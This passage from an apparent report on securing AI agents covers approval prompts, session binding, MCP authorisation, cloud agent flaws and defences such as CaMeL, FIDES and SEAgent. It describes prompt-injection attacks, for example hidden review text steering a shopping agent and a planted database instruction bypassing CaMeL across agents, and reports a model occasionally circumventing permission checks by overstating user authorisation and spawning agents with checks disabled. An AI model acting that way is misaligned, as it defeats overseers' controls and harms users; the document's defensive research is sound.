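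Human approval loses its advantage if people approve out of habit, and figures on how often they do this with agents are scarce. In the GitHub case, Invariant Labs only suspected that many developers choose "Always Allow". A high approval rate wouldn't prove carelessness, because most calls an agent proposes are harmless. A better test would mix harmful calls with routine ones and count how many of the harmful ones people approve.

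Product design offers some indirect evidence that users are unwilling to read every approval prompt. Codex has a mode called "Approve for me", in which a model reviews the actions, and Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code. He and colleagues explain that automatic review reduces the need for frequent human approval. Companies would have less reason to build automatic review if users were willing to read every prompt. But it replaces a person's judgement with a model's, and a planted instruction can mislead the reviewing model too.

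An approval step is also weak if the agent decides when to ask. Tabbit's *OpenAI system card* (2026), a second-hand summary, gives GPT-5.6 Sol's scores for seeking confirmation while controlling a computer as 0.98 for financial actions, 0.99 for other high-risk actions and 0.93 in general. These are good scores for a model, but 0.98 implies that it fails to ask about one financial action in fifty, whereas ordinary code can pause every payment.

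Agents occasionally get around permission checks even when no attacker is involved. Anthropic's internal monitoring found that its model, in rare cases, worked around broken permission checks or safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases it started other agents with the checks turned off. This happened in fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored responses, and the aim was to finish the user's task. Permission checks should therefore run in code that the agent can't change.

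For a prompt to be useful, it has to show the fact that would make a careful person refuse. Several of the attacks described earlier suggest what that is:

| Attack | What the person needed to see |
| --- | --- |
| Issue on the Pacman repository | The name of the private repository, and the exact text that the agent was about to publish |
| Guest's message with a false ID | Whose ID it was, and that it came from a message and not from the owner |
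| Hidden text in an Azure DevOps pull request | Every action the agent proposed, including the ones that the hidden text told it to leave out of its summary |
| BodySnatcher | The question itself, on the real administrator's own device |

Code should build the approval prompt from the tool call, because a summary by the agent may repeat the attacker's description of the action. A user is much less likely to approve "Post the contents of a private file where anyone can read it?" by accident than "Continue with setup?", which gives almost no information about the action.

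An approval prompt can catch horizontal escalation only if it shows whose data or account the call affects. For vertical escalation, it should also show who made the request and whether that person could do the same thing without the agent. An administrator who sees only "Add user to group" may assume it is routine. If the prompt also shows that the request came from a ticket whose author would gain administrator rights, the administrator has a reason to stop and check.

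Approval prompts take time to read, so if an agent shows one for every file it opens, its user will soon stop reading them. A developer can keep them rare by letting the agent read public pages and draft text without approval, and requiring it only when the agent is about to open another person's data, send something out or change someone's rights.

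## Checking authority before each tool call runs

The main defence against vertical escalation is to have ordinary code check authority before an agent's tool call runs, as web applications already do when a customer opens an invoice or tries to change a price. An approval prompt works only if somebody reads it, whereas code can apply the same test to every call.

### Session binding

With session binding, every tool call runs with the logged-in user's credentials. NCC Group gives the example of an agent that can delete users from a web application. The delete function should require the same session token that the user's browser would have to send, and check it just as strictly. If a standard user persuades the agent to call the function, the application rejects the call, as it would if the user had sent the request directly.

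The surrounding code can take the token from the user's session and add it to the call, so the model doesn't need to see it. A token in the model's context could end up on a public page, as Gemini CLI's GitHub token did in Aikido's test.

Code should also supply any value that identifies the user. If the model fills in the user ID for a password change, any text in its context can influence whose password changes. NCC Group recommends that the server look up the ID and pass it to the function. Developers should treat a model's output like values from a browser, which web developers already distrust because users can alter them.

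In the example shop, the buying function would take the product and quantity from the model but the account from the session. An agent in the shopper's session then couldn't buy using the reviewer's account, because the model can't specify an account. Session binding therefore also stops the simplest horizontal escalation, in which a user asks the agent for something that belongs to someone else.

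Brauchler's slides show two ways to build this. In pinning, the server keeps track of whose session the agent is working in and attaches that user's authorisation to each call. In proxying, the call is sent through the user's own session, for example through the browser. NCC Group thinks the browser route offers the greatest assurance, since the agent's call then goes through the same public interface as the user's clicks. But it wouldn't suit an agent that keeps working after the user closes the browser.

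### Why checks on individual functions fail open

A developer could instead give the agent the application's service credential and add a permission check to each dangerous function. NCC Group warns that this design tends to fail open, meaning a mistake leaves access unrestricted. If the shop has forty such functions and the developer adds a check to only thirty-nine, any customer can use the fortieth with the application's full rights. The missing check may go unnoticed because the function still works.

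Session binding fails closed. If the developer forgets to attach the token, the function treats the call as unauthenticated and rejects it. The feature then doesn't work, so the developer is likely to find the mistake in the first test.

However, this protection depends on the application's existing checks. If the server doesn't check the privileges of whoever requests a price change, a shopper can change prices, and so can an agent with the shopper's token. Session binding also requires a session, which the callers who took over Instagram accounts didn't have.

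Another difficulty is that some outside services can't identify the application's users. A payment company might give a shop one key for all its business and have no record of which customer is chatting with the shop's agent. The shop's own code then has to decide whether to allow each payment. This is per-call authorisation, in which ordinary code checks, before each tool call runs, that the caller may take that action with those values.

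### What three agent frameworks leave to the developer

Many developers build agents on a framework, a library that handles the loop of reading and running the model's tool calls. In June 2026, Mellafe Zuvic published an audit of LlamaIndex, LangChain and its companion LangGraph, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. He read specific versions of their public source code to find out whether anything checked the values in a call by default before the function ran.

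All three limited which functions the model could call, which Mellafe Zuvic calls capability gating. None authorised the values by default.

| Framework | What it limits by default | What it leaves unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | Which functions the agent has and, in common cases, the form of their input | Whether a well-formed value is an authorised one |
| LlamaIndex | Which functions the agent has | Whether the values that the model supplies are authorised |
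| Stripe Agent Toolkit | A fixed list of actions, and whatever limits the Stripe key carries | Whether this amount, customer or redirect address is authorised |

A check on form can require an account number to be text, but a thief's account number would pass as well as a merchant's. To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic built a LangChain agent with a mock payment system and gave the framework a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain ran it. The fixed call stood in for a misled model's output, so the test shows what the framework does after an injection has succeeded. A companion test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

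The frameworks' developers could fairly reply that a general-purpose library doesn't know which accounts a particular shop has approved. All the audited frameworks let developers add checks, and LangChain has optional middleware that asks a person. The audit identifies what developers have to add but doesn't measure how many forget. It also didn't cover Stripe's remote MCP server, which might run its own checks. Mellafe Zuvic presents the gaps as candidates for hardening and doesn't class them as vulnerabilities. But the gaps mean that safety depends on developers remembering to add a check, which NCC Group warns against.

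### One payout through ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's own remedy, ScopeGate, compares each call with a policy that the system's operators have written, and no model takes part in the decision. In the test, the policy let the agent update payout accounts but approved only one account, the merchant's. The call that LangChain had run went through these stages:

| Stage | What ScopeGate checks | Result for the payout call |
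| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | The function is in the policy | Passes, because the agent may update payout accounts |
| Authorisation | Every restricted value is on its approved list | Fails, because the attacker's account is not on the list |
| Money ceiling | The amount of a payment or refund is a finite number between zero and a limit | Not reached |
| Idempotency | Trusted code has supplied a key that identifies the operation, so that the payment system can recognise a repeat | Not reached |
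| Default deny | The call has passed every earlier stage without an error | Not reached |

ScopeGate denied the call at the second stage, so the function never ran and the payouts continued to go to the merchant. The attacker's text could change the account in the model's call but not the list of approved accounts.

That protection disappears if the model can influence the list, because an attacker would first have the agent approve the new account. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from a model's output, even indirectly. This rules out a policy that a model drafted in advance, so the requirement is hard to meet for developers who let AI write their configuration files.

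Such a check can easily go wrong, as the money stage shows. An early version of ScopeGate refused a payment if the amount was greater than the limit. An amount set to the special value "not a number" got through, because a greater-than comparison with that value is always false. The current version refuses any amount that isn't a finite number within the permitted range.

### What the tests of ScopeGate show

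Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 altered calls against ScopeGate, using tricks such as look-alike letters, invisible characters and variant function names. None got through. He then had another model, GLM-5.2, attack ScopeGate for 40 rounds and told the model why each call had failed. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorised attempts, and ScopeGate denied them all. Nine other rounds produced malformed calls, and two produced legitimate calls, which ScopeGate allowed.

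In mock payment scenarios, GPT-4o mini, GLM-4.5 Air and Latam-GPT were each misled into attempting an unauthorised payout in 10 out of 10 trials. ScopeGate denied every attempt. Unlike defences that rely on a model's judgement, it worked even though the models failed to resist the attack.

The evidence is limited in other ways. One person designed the control, wrote most of the attacks and reported the results, and no real money moved. ScopeGate allowed all 10 legitimate calls in a test for false refusals, but a control that wrongly refused a tenth of legitimate calls would still allow all 10 about a third of the time.

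ScopeGate's published algorithm also has limits that the tests don't cover. It denies any function missing from the policy, but it checks only the values for which the operator has written a list, so it fails open if the operator forgets one. The money ceiling applies to each call separately, so an agent could still make many small refunds that together exceed it.

The approved list also has to match the user. Suppose a platform pays a thousand merchants and puts all their accounts on one list. A malicious merchant could have another merchant's payouts sent to their own account, and ScopeGate's check would pass because that account is on the list. To stop this horizontal escalation, the operator has to load a separate list for each merchant, using the identity from the session.

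Some functions are too general for such lists. Claude could run any command on Cline's pipeline machine, and nobody could list every harmless command in advance. A developer would first have to replace the command-running function with narrower ones, as Khan recommended.

### Acting for a user or as a service

The shop's session token does not work with another company's file store or calendar. Programs usually reach such services through OAuth, a standard that lets a program act for a user without learning the user's password. The user logs in at an authorisation server and approves the program's request, and the server issues the program an access token with limited rights.

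An agent can also act as a service with its own account. This is reasonable for a job that belongs to no particular user, such as a nightly stock report. But if the agent takes requests from many people, each of them can try to use all of the account's permissions. A delegated token instead limits the agent to one user's rights, and usually to only some of them.

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes a desktop assistant whose user wants a presentation from the company's file store, which is an MCP server. The assistant has never used the file store, so it sends a request without a token. The file store refuses the request and directs the assistant to the authorisation server. The assistant opens that server's page in the user's browser, names the file store as where it will use the token, and asks for read access to one collection. Once the user approves, the assistant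 receives a token and sends it with every later request.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the specification that took effect in July, requires the file store to reject any token that was not issued for it. Otherwise, a malicious server that received a user's token could use it to access another server that trusts the same authorisation server.

The file store may need data from another service to answer the request. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the file store from passing on the user's token and requires a separate token for the other service. One way to get that token is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a 2020 standard that lets a server trade the token it received for a new one. The new token can name both the user and the program acting for them, so the next service can check the user's rights and record the program's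 involvement.

*Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) counts six changes to authorisation in the July revision of MCP and finds no fundamentally new concept among them. One change requires the assistant to check which authorisation server sent a response, if the response identifies the server. This prevents a malicious server from passing itself off as an honest one.

### Gaps in the MCP rules

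Authorisation remains optional in MCP, and the authorisation rules don't apply to servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the agent. These servers should take their credentials from the machine's settings, so a developer can still give a local server a long-lived key to every repository they own. For remote servers, the specification recommends short-lived tokens but doesn't require them.

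Rights can also grow during a task. If the assistant tries to delete a file with a token that only permits reading, the file store refuses and names the missing permission, which OAuth calls a scope. The assistant can then ask for a wider token. If A is the set of scopes it has already requested and B is the set that the new operation needs, the specification tells it to ask for

A ∪ B

This saves the user from approving the same thing twice, but it adds rights as the task goes on. The least-trusted-author rule removes them, because it allows only the rights shared by everyone whose text is in the context. Late in a long task, an agent may have read the most text from strangers while holding the token with its broadest permissions.

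The user normally has to approve a wider token, but may do so just because the agent asked. Dissanayaka also notes that OAuth records consent only once, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never imagined. She writes that OAuth can show that a grant is valid, but not whether the agent should have requested it.

The MCP specification's section on confused deputies covers a narrower problem than the one agents have. When a server connects many client programs to an outside service under one fixed identity, an attacker could obtain a token without the user's consent. The specification therefore requires the server to get the user's consent for each newly registered client. This rule doesn't stop an agent from obeying instructions in a stranger's file.

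The protocol's maintainers also want to support agents that run without a user present. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge that authorisation is still designed for a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents that run in the cloud, act for an absent user or hand narrower tasks to other agents. They made agent identity a priority in August, and want servers to recognise agents through existing standards instead of pasted keys and long-lived tokens.

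They also plan to finish work on proof of possession. At present, anyone who obtains an MCP token can use it until it expires. With proof of possession, the caller would also have to show that it holds the token's secret key, so a token pasted into a public page would be useless to whoever found it. Proof of possession would not stop the Comet attack, because there the agent itself used the victim's logins.

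### When agents share an account or an environment

Agents that act as services need separate identities too, or a weakness in one can expose what the others can access. In July 2026, the security company Varonis published details of a flaw in Dialogflow CX, a Google service for building customer-support chatbots. The flaw looks at first like an example of this problem.

Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) describes how a developer who could edit one chatbot could take control of others in the same Google Cloud project. The attacker could then read customers' conversations and make the bots ask for passwords. This horizontal escalation came from a shared environment rather than a shared identity. Developers could add their own code to a chatbot, and Google ran that code for all the project's chatbots in one environment. The file that ran all this code was writable, so code from one chatbot could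 replace it.

A permission that appeared to let people edit content actually let them run code (The Hacker News, 2026). An attacker didn't have to fool a model to exploit this flaw, and checks on the models' tool calls wouldn't have helped. The flaw affected only chatbots with custom code, and an attacker needed editing rights on one of them, so the most likely attackers were a malicious insider or someone using a developer's stolen account.

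The environment also exposed a token for a Google-managed account, but the account had few privileges. Google made a first fix in April 2026 and resolved the problem in June, about seven months after Varonis reported it. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026), Google said it knew of no compromised customers. Varonis didn't know of any either, but an attack would have left few traces because Google's logs didn't record when the file was replaced.

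A shared identity did cause a security problem in Vertex AI, another Google service for running agents. *Double Agents*, by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined Google's default account for agents. Google created one account per project and product, not one per agent. The researchers deployed an agent with a tool that extracted the account's credentials, then used those credentials to read all the data in the project's storage.

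An agent that only answers questions about opening hours doesn't need that access, but it would have had it by default. The test shows how much an attacker would gain by getting the agent's credentials. Because the researchers built the malicious agent themselves, it doesn't show that a stranger could get the same credentials out of a well-built one.

Account permissions also limited the damage. The credentials' scopes covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but a program needs permissions for the account itself as well as a suitable scope. Google didn't grant those permissions by default, so the scopes alone gave no access to anyone's mail.

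Google responded by documenting more clearly which accounts Vertex AI uses. It recommends that customers replace the default with a dedicated account that has only the permissions the agent needs. Customers have to make this change themselves, but it limits what one compromised agent can reach. If every agent has its own account, the logs can also be used to identify which one acted.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), an entry in a database kept by Spain's cybersecurity institute, describes an identity flaw that Dialogflow had before Rogue Agent. Developers who could edit a chatbot's connections to outside services could make those connections use the access token of Dialogflow's own service account. This extended their rights from one chatbot to resources across the project, which is vertical escalation. Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

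Giving an agent its own account doesn't limit what each user can reach through it. If a shop's AI assistant serves a thousand customers from its own account, it reads all their orders under the same identity. The shop still needs session binding, which ties each session to the logged-in customer, to keep one customer from seeing another's orders.

### What a valid session cannot show

Session binding answers the question of whose rights a call uses. It doesn't establish whose idea the call was, as two cases from the example shop show:

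| What happens | Whose words prompt the call | Whose session it uses | What the server does |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The shopper asks the agent to cut the price of a kettle | The shopper's | The shopper's | Refuses, because a shopper may not change prices |
| The agent reads a review with a hidden instruction to buy ten kettles | The reviewer's | The shopper's | Allows the purchase, because a shopper may buy kettles |

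Siu and colleagues treat these as separate requirements. Ordinary access control covers who may use which resource. Source authorisation, their term, requires the instruction to come from an authenticated source, such as the logged-in user. The price cut fails access control, while the purchase passes it but fails source authorisation. The server can't check the source from the call alone, because the call would be identical if the shopper really wanted ten kettles.

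Per-call authorisation can reduce the harm. The shop could limit how much an agent spends per order, or deliver only to addresses the shopper has saved. But it can't list in advance which products each shopper will want. Reading is even harder to restrict this way, since an email agent has to open its user's inbox, where login codes arrive among many other messages.

If the reader is an administrator, the same gap allows vertical escalation, as in Costello's ticket attack on ServiceNow.

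Brauchler's slides suggest estimating the remaining risk by imagining that an attacker has replaced every model that reads untrusted text. In the shopper's session, that attacker couldn't change a price or access another customer's account, but could spend the shopper's money and close the shopper's account.

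## Keeping untrusted text away from powerful functions

A designer can assume that a hostile review will mislead any model that reads it, and limit what that model can do. An agent that summarises reviews doesn't need the ability to buy kettles. If the shop uses separate models for summarising and buying, a hostile review can still spoil the summary, but it can't cause a purchase with the shopper's money.

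### The Rule of Two

In October 2025 Meta proposed a simple version of this idea, the Agents Rule of Two. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these three properties:

- It reads text from untrusted sources.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or send information out.

A task that needs all three properties requires human supervision or another reliable check. The Comet assistant had all three when it summarised a Reddit page, so it would have broken the rule. The rule resembles Willison's "lethal trifecta", but the rule's third property also covers actions that cause harm without leaking data, such as deleting a file.

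The rule is easy to apply, but the count depends on what the designer recognises as sensitive. A reviewer of Cline's issue-sorting workflow might have counted only two properties, untrusted text and the power to run commands, and approved it. The reviewer might have missed the publishing keys because they could be reached through a cache shared with another workflow.

An agent can also follow the rule and still allow vertical escalation. If the example shop treats a logged-in shopper as trusted, an agent with a service credential has only two of the properties, but the shopper can still ask it to cut a price.

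### A review summary in the gatekeeper design

Brauchler's *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, a follow-up to his essay on design principles, warns against the same three-way combination and describes three designs that avoid it. He says NCC Group has seen such designs work in real deployments, though he names no clients and gives no figures.

The gatekeeper, which he considers probably the easiest to build, divides the work between two models. In the example shop, a request for a review summary would go through these steps:

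1. The shopper asks what other customers think of a kettle. A user-facing model, which can buy things and manage the account, reads the question and outputs a call for a review summary.
2. The shop's server code fetches the reviews and gives them to a data-facing model, which has no functions.
3. The data-facing model writes the summary. If a review tells it to buy ten kettles, it may try to obey, but it can only produce text.
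4. The server code puts the summary into the reply that the shopper sees.
5. In the user-facing model's copy of the conversation, the code replaces the summary with a fixed placeholder.

Both can be instances of the same underlying model, because the protection comes from what each instance can read and do.

A developer could easily forget the last step because the attack appears to have already failed. But the user-facing model can make purchases, and it rereads the whole conversation when the shopper next asks a question, such as one about delivery times. If the summary is still there and repeats the reviewer's instruction, the model will read that instruction too. The placeholder therefore has to replace the summary for as long as the conversation lasts.

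Hiding the summary from the user-facing model makes the agent less fluent. If the shopper asks whether the lid problem is common, the user-facing model has no record that any review mentioned a lid, so it has to pass the question to the data-facing model, which can read the reviews again.

Brauchler says a malicious review can then do no worse than make the summary wrong. This is true if the data-facing model has no private data, or if the shop displays its output as plain text. Otherwise, a review could leak the shopper's address through an image, as in the attack on Copilot. A wrong summary can also persuade the shopper to buy a bad kettle, but a dishonest review could always do that.

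The gatekeeper protects against horizontal escalation through planted text. It doesn't stop the shopper from asking for a price cut, because that request properly goes to the user-facing model. The shop still needs session binding to guard against such requests.

### Orchestration trees and state machines

A shop assistant with many jobs may need more than two models. In an orchestration tree, a root model receives the user's request and a list of the specialised models it has recently used, then chooses one to handle the request. Each specialised model, or leaf, has one narrow job, such as reading the weather or changing account details. The root never receives a leaf's output.

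Some requests need more information to route. A branch model between the root and the leaves can read that information, such as descriptions of the shop's services, before it picks a leaf. A hostile description could mislead the branch, but the attacker would gain control only of the leaves below it, because text moves only down the tree.

A leaf may have several functions if all its data is equally trustworthy. Brauchler's example of a bad leaf reads text from the public and can also edit fields that only the current user may change.

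An attacker who can get text into anything the tree's root reads can direct every leaf, which makes the system no safer than a single model. The gatekeeper's user-facing model has the same weakness. As the product grows, developers may also be tempted to pass one leaf's output to another, and each such exception needs its own check that the receiving leaf can trust the data.

An application can also separate functions by working as a state machine, which is in one state at a time and makes only a few functions available in each. An IT support agent might begin in a general conversation and move to a password state when the user asks for a reset. It cannot access payroll in that state, and it returns to the general conversation afterwards.

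The decision to change state is the weak point, since an attacker could write a review meant to move the agent from reading to buying. Brauchler's strictest remedy is to mask the reviews and base that decision on the user's own words. Alternatively, a review can trigger the change, but the buying state starts without the earlier text and waits for a new instruction from the user. Each state can also contain its own orchestration tree.

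State machines suit products with fixed procedures. Users can't see the states, so they may ask for something the current state doesn't allow and not understand why the request fails. Large state machines are also hard to debug.

### Values that can cross

These designs would be of little use if the model that reads untrusted text couldn't return any information. The shopper may want to buy the raincoat that other customers recommend, so the user-facing model needs information that identifies that raincoat.

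In an example from Brauchler's slides, the data-facing model reads the reviews and recommends coat 33. Ordinary code passes only the product's identifier to the user-facing model, without any of the reviewers' words. When the user asks to buy that raincoat, the agent asks them to confirm the purchase of coat 33.

A number or a choice from a fixed list is safe in this sense because it is too small to contain an instruction. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. A yes or no carries at most one bit, a quantity from one to ten about 3.3, and a product from a catalogue of a thousand about ten, all far less than a sentence telling the agent to buy something and hide the purchase.

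Code must enforce the limit, because the planted text could also mislead a second model that did the checking. The code can check that a quantity is a whole number between one and ten and reject anything else. The product identifier should be the shop's own number rather than the product's name, because the seller writes the name and could put an instruction in it.

But a value that can't contain an instruction can still be wrong:

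| Value that crosses | What an attacker can still do |
| --- | --- |
| A quantity from one to ten | Make the agent suggest ten when the shopper needs one |
| A product from the catalogue | Make the agent recommend the attacker's own product |
| A yes or no on whether an email asks for a meeting | Put an unwanted meeting in the calendar |
| A choice from a list of suggested functions | Make the agent suggest the most harmful function on the list |

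The number of bits is therefore a poor measure of the possible harm. One bit is enough to open a front door if the agent opens it whenever the answer is yes. Brauchler relies on the user to catch a wrong quantity before the purchase. Developers can also leave dangerous functions off the list.

### Tracking who wrote a value and who may read it

The NCC designs work by separating whole models, and a developer has to decide in advance which data each model may see. Another approach labels every piece of data and uses code to check, on each call, whether the agent may send that data to the intended destination.

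Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe labels that can hold two sets of people. Let W(*x*) be the people who may have written some text *x*, and R(*x*) the people allowed to read it. If a model combines *x* and *y* into a new text *z*, the labels combine as follows:

W(*z*) = W(*x*) ∪ W(*y*)

R(*z*) = R(*x*) ∩ R(*y*)

Anyone who wrote part of the material may have shaped the result, and only people who could read all of it may see the result. The W sets record the authors, as the least-trusted-author rule requires. The R sets prevent the leak that rule allows. Code lets a text *z* go to an audience D only when D ⊆ R(*z*). Outside the shop, only the shopper may read their home address, but anyone can read a product page, so the agent couldn't publish the address there.

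Security engineers have long tracked data through ordinary programs in this way. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) explains why the older tools work poorly on agents. These tools follow a value as a program copies it from one place in memory to another, but a language model paraphrases, summarises and translates, so an attacker's text can still influence the output when none of its original wording remains. Untrusted text can also influence which tool the agent chooses without appearing anywhere in the call.

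Costa and colleagues label a model's output based on everything the model read. This cautious approach is reliable, but after one untrusted email the whole conversation counts as untrusted. CaMeL and FIDES, two systems from 2025, try to prevent this by keeping untrusted text out of the planning model's context.

### CaMeL: a plan made before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model with tools and another without. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends CaMeL and describes its parts. For example, a user might ask for a summary of the latest meeting notes to be sent to the client whose address is in the notes.

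1. **Planning.** The planning model sees the request but not the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the notes, extracts the address, writes the summary and sends it.
2. **Running.** An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. **Reading.** A second model, with no tools, reads the notes and returns the address and the summary. The interpreter tags both with where they came from and who may read them.
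4. **Checking.** Before the email goes out, a policy examines the call, its values and their tags, and allows or denies it.

If the notes contain a planted instruction to forward every contract, nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards contracts. Untrusted text can't add a tool call to the plan, a property researchers call control-flow integrity.

The planted text can still change the values, as the guest's false ID did in the smart-home test. Here, it could replace the client's address with the attacker's. Only the policy check can stop this, for example by blocking the email because the attacker isn't allowed to read the notes.

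### CaMeL with several agents

In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents in which a coordinating agent hands tasks to specialised ones (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*). They found a way to bypass CaMeL even when every agent ran it.

In their demonstration, a user asks the system to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinator's plan has a database agent fetch the details and a notification agent send them. The database contains a planted instruction to email the details to an outsider as well. The coordinator's and database agent's plans don't change, because their planning models never receive the data. But the coordinator then puts the summary in its message telling the notification agent what to do. The notification agent treats that message as its user's request, so its planning model receives the planted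 instruction and adds the email to its plan.

He et al. found a similar failure in coding agents, where the software relabelled a file's text as a user message. Peters-Gill et al.'s remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits every message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving agent's planning model doesn't see the variables' contents.

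They built a benchmark for agent teams, MultiAgentDojo, from AgentDojo, a standard collection of simulated office, banking, Slack and travel tasks. Attack figures are the share of 949 attacks in which the agents completed the attacker's action, and task figures are the share of ordinary tasks completed without an attack:

| Model | Attacks, undefended | Attacks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, undefended | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
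| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL with any model. Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark as a security test, so its task figures cover only the other 45.

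GPT-5.5 also scored zero with no defence, so a zero on this benchmark can be weak evidence that a defence works. The benchmark's attacks no longer work on that model, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive ones might. They also ran CaMeL without any policies on where values may flow, because the choice of policies would have been arbitrary. Their zeros therefore cover only attacks that needed a new action, and don't show that CaMeL would stop somebody from swapping an address.

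The guarantee also depends on the interpreter, which can lose track of an untrusted value's influence when that value decides which branch of the program runs. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025), which proposes changes for use in companies, says that strong guarantees about information flow are difficult to make in Python.

### FIDES: hiding only what is untrusted

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets its planning model choose one step at a time instead of requiring a complete plan at the start. It shows the model trusted tool results, but stores untrusted data in variables and shows the model only their names. For example, FIDES might hide an email's subject and body but leave its date visible.

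The planning model can pass a hidden variable to a tool or have a separate model without tools answer a question about it. Suppose the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event. The separate model reads the emails and outputs yes or no. If the output is yes, the separate model extracts the date and participants into another variable, which the planning model sends to the calendar without reading its contents. An attacker could use an email to add a fake meeting but couldn't get the planning model to delete the inbox.

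The planning model may also read a variable's full contents. FIDES then marks the conversation as untrusted, and its policies block consequential actions from that point on.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Without a defence, 152 attacks succeeded. With FIDES running but its policies switched off, 21 succeeded, because the model sometimes opened a variable and followed the instructions inside. With the policies on, none succeeded.

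The benchmark's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks against the full system, but the researchers removed them after inspecting them by hand. Across the designs they tested, they excluded calls that a policy had blocked, actions that the policies allowed, and attacks that only altered text, such as a planted email that ruins a summary. They had also marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the benchmark's attacks used. A company labelling its own data would have to guess where attacks might come from, and a field wrongly marked as trusted would be open to attack.

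With this model, the undefended agent completed 84 per cent of tasks, averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, while FIDES with policies completed only 50 per cent. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES did 8 percentage points better than an ordinary agent under policy checks. That is the right comparison for a company that has already decided to enforce such policies, but not for one deciding whether to. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent under policy checks doubled to 16 points.

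### SEAgent: rules about paths

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent monitors an agent's actions without changing how the agent plans. SEAgent records each exchange between users, agents, tools and document stores as an arrow in a graph. Before a tool runs, code checks the path that led to it against a set of rules.

Each tool has labels that describe what it acts on, what it does, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or trustworthy. One rule blocks any path from an external, unfiltered source to a tool that writes or executes something of moderate or high sensitivity. In the example shop, this would stop the agent from making a purchase after reading a review, however the review was worded. A developer who adds a tool has to label it but doesn't need to write new rules.

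SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests on AgentDojo and an extended version of InjecAgent. On AgentDojo, the undefended agent completed the attacker's action in 39.1 per cent of cases. Ji and colleagues measured usefulness on other benchmarks, so their results don't show how well SEAgent completes ordinary AgentDojo tasks. On API-Bank, a collection of tool-using tasks, SEAgent got 68.3 per cent of calls right, compared with 73.0 per cent for the undefended agent. The rule against writing after reading external text would interfere with many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, which ask the agent to read a file and then pay or change something.

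The zero also depends on the rules and labels. SEAgent allows a call if no rule matches its path, so it doesn't block dangers its operator overlooked. In the tested set, the rule against sending out private data covered only the email-sending tool, so blocking a leak through an image URL would need a separate rule.

Labels can also cause problems. SEAgent raised two false alarms on API-Bank, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would remove the false alarms but would also let anyone who edits an article influence a sensitive action. SEAgent labels the tool rather than the person who wrote the text, so it can't tell a careful editor from a hostile one.

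### Comparing the costs

| System | Attacks completed, undefended and defended | Tasks, undefended and defended | Extra cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CaMeL in each agent, GPT-4.1 | 36.1% and 0.5% (MultiAgentDojo) | 78.4% and 38.1% (MultiAgentDojo) | 1.88 times the tokens, in a version for computer use |
| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 and 0 attacks (AgentDojo) | 84% and 50% (AgentDojo) | 29.6 times the tokens, in a version for computer use |
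| SEAgent | 39.1% and 0% (AgentDojo) | 73.0% and 68.3% of calls correct (API-Bank) | About a third more tokens on short tasks |

Tokens are the units of text that providers use to charge for a model. The figures for CaMeL and FIDES come from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), which adapted both systems to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. FIDES used many more tokens there because it calls the planning model again at every step, with the whole history, while CaMeL plans once. SEAgent used 32 to 39 per cent fewer tokens than an undefended team of agents in longer conversations because its memory passes on only the relevant history, but its rules were turned off in that test.

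The rows come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared ten defences more fairly on five models, including CaMeL and FIDES's rivals but not SEAgent. The attacker was a program that rewrote its text after seeing which attempts succeeded. CaMeL gave the best protection overall but caused the largest loss of completed tasks on four of the five models.

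### Tasks that depend on what a document says

That loss is the main objection to these designs, because people often want an agent to find out what to do by reading. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) write in *Learning to Inject* that agents "sacrifice the flexibility" that makes them useful when the plan is fixed first. Tramèr also co-wrote CaMeL, so the objection comes from someone who understands the design.

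Ma and colleagues sort tasks by how much the user leaves to the document:

- "Change my address" followed by the address leaves nothing open.
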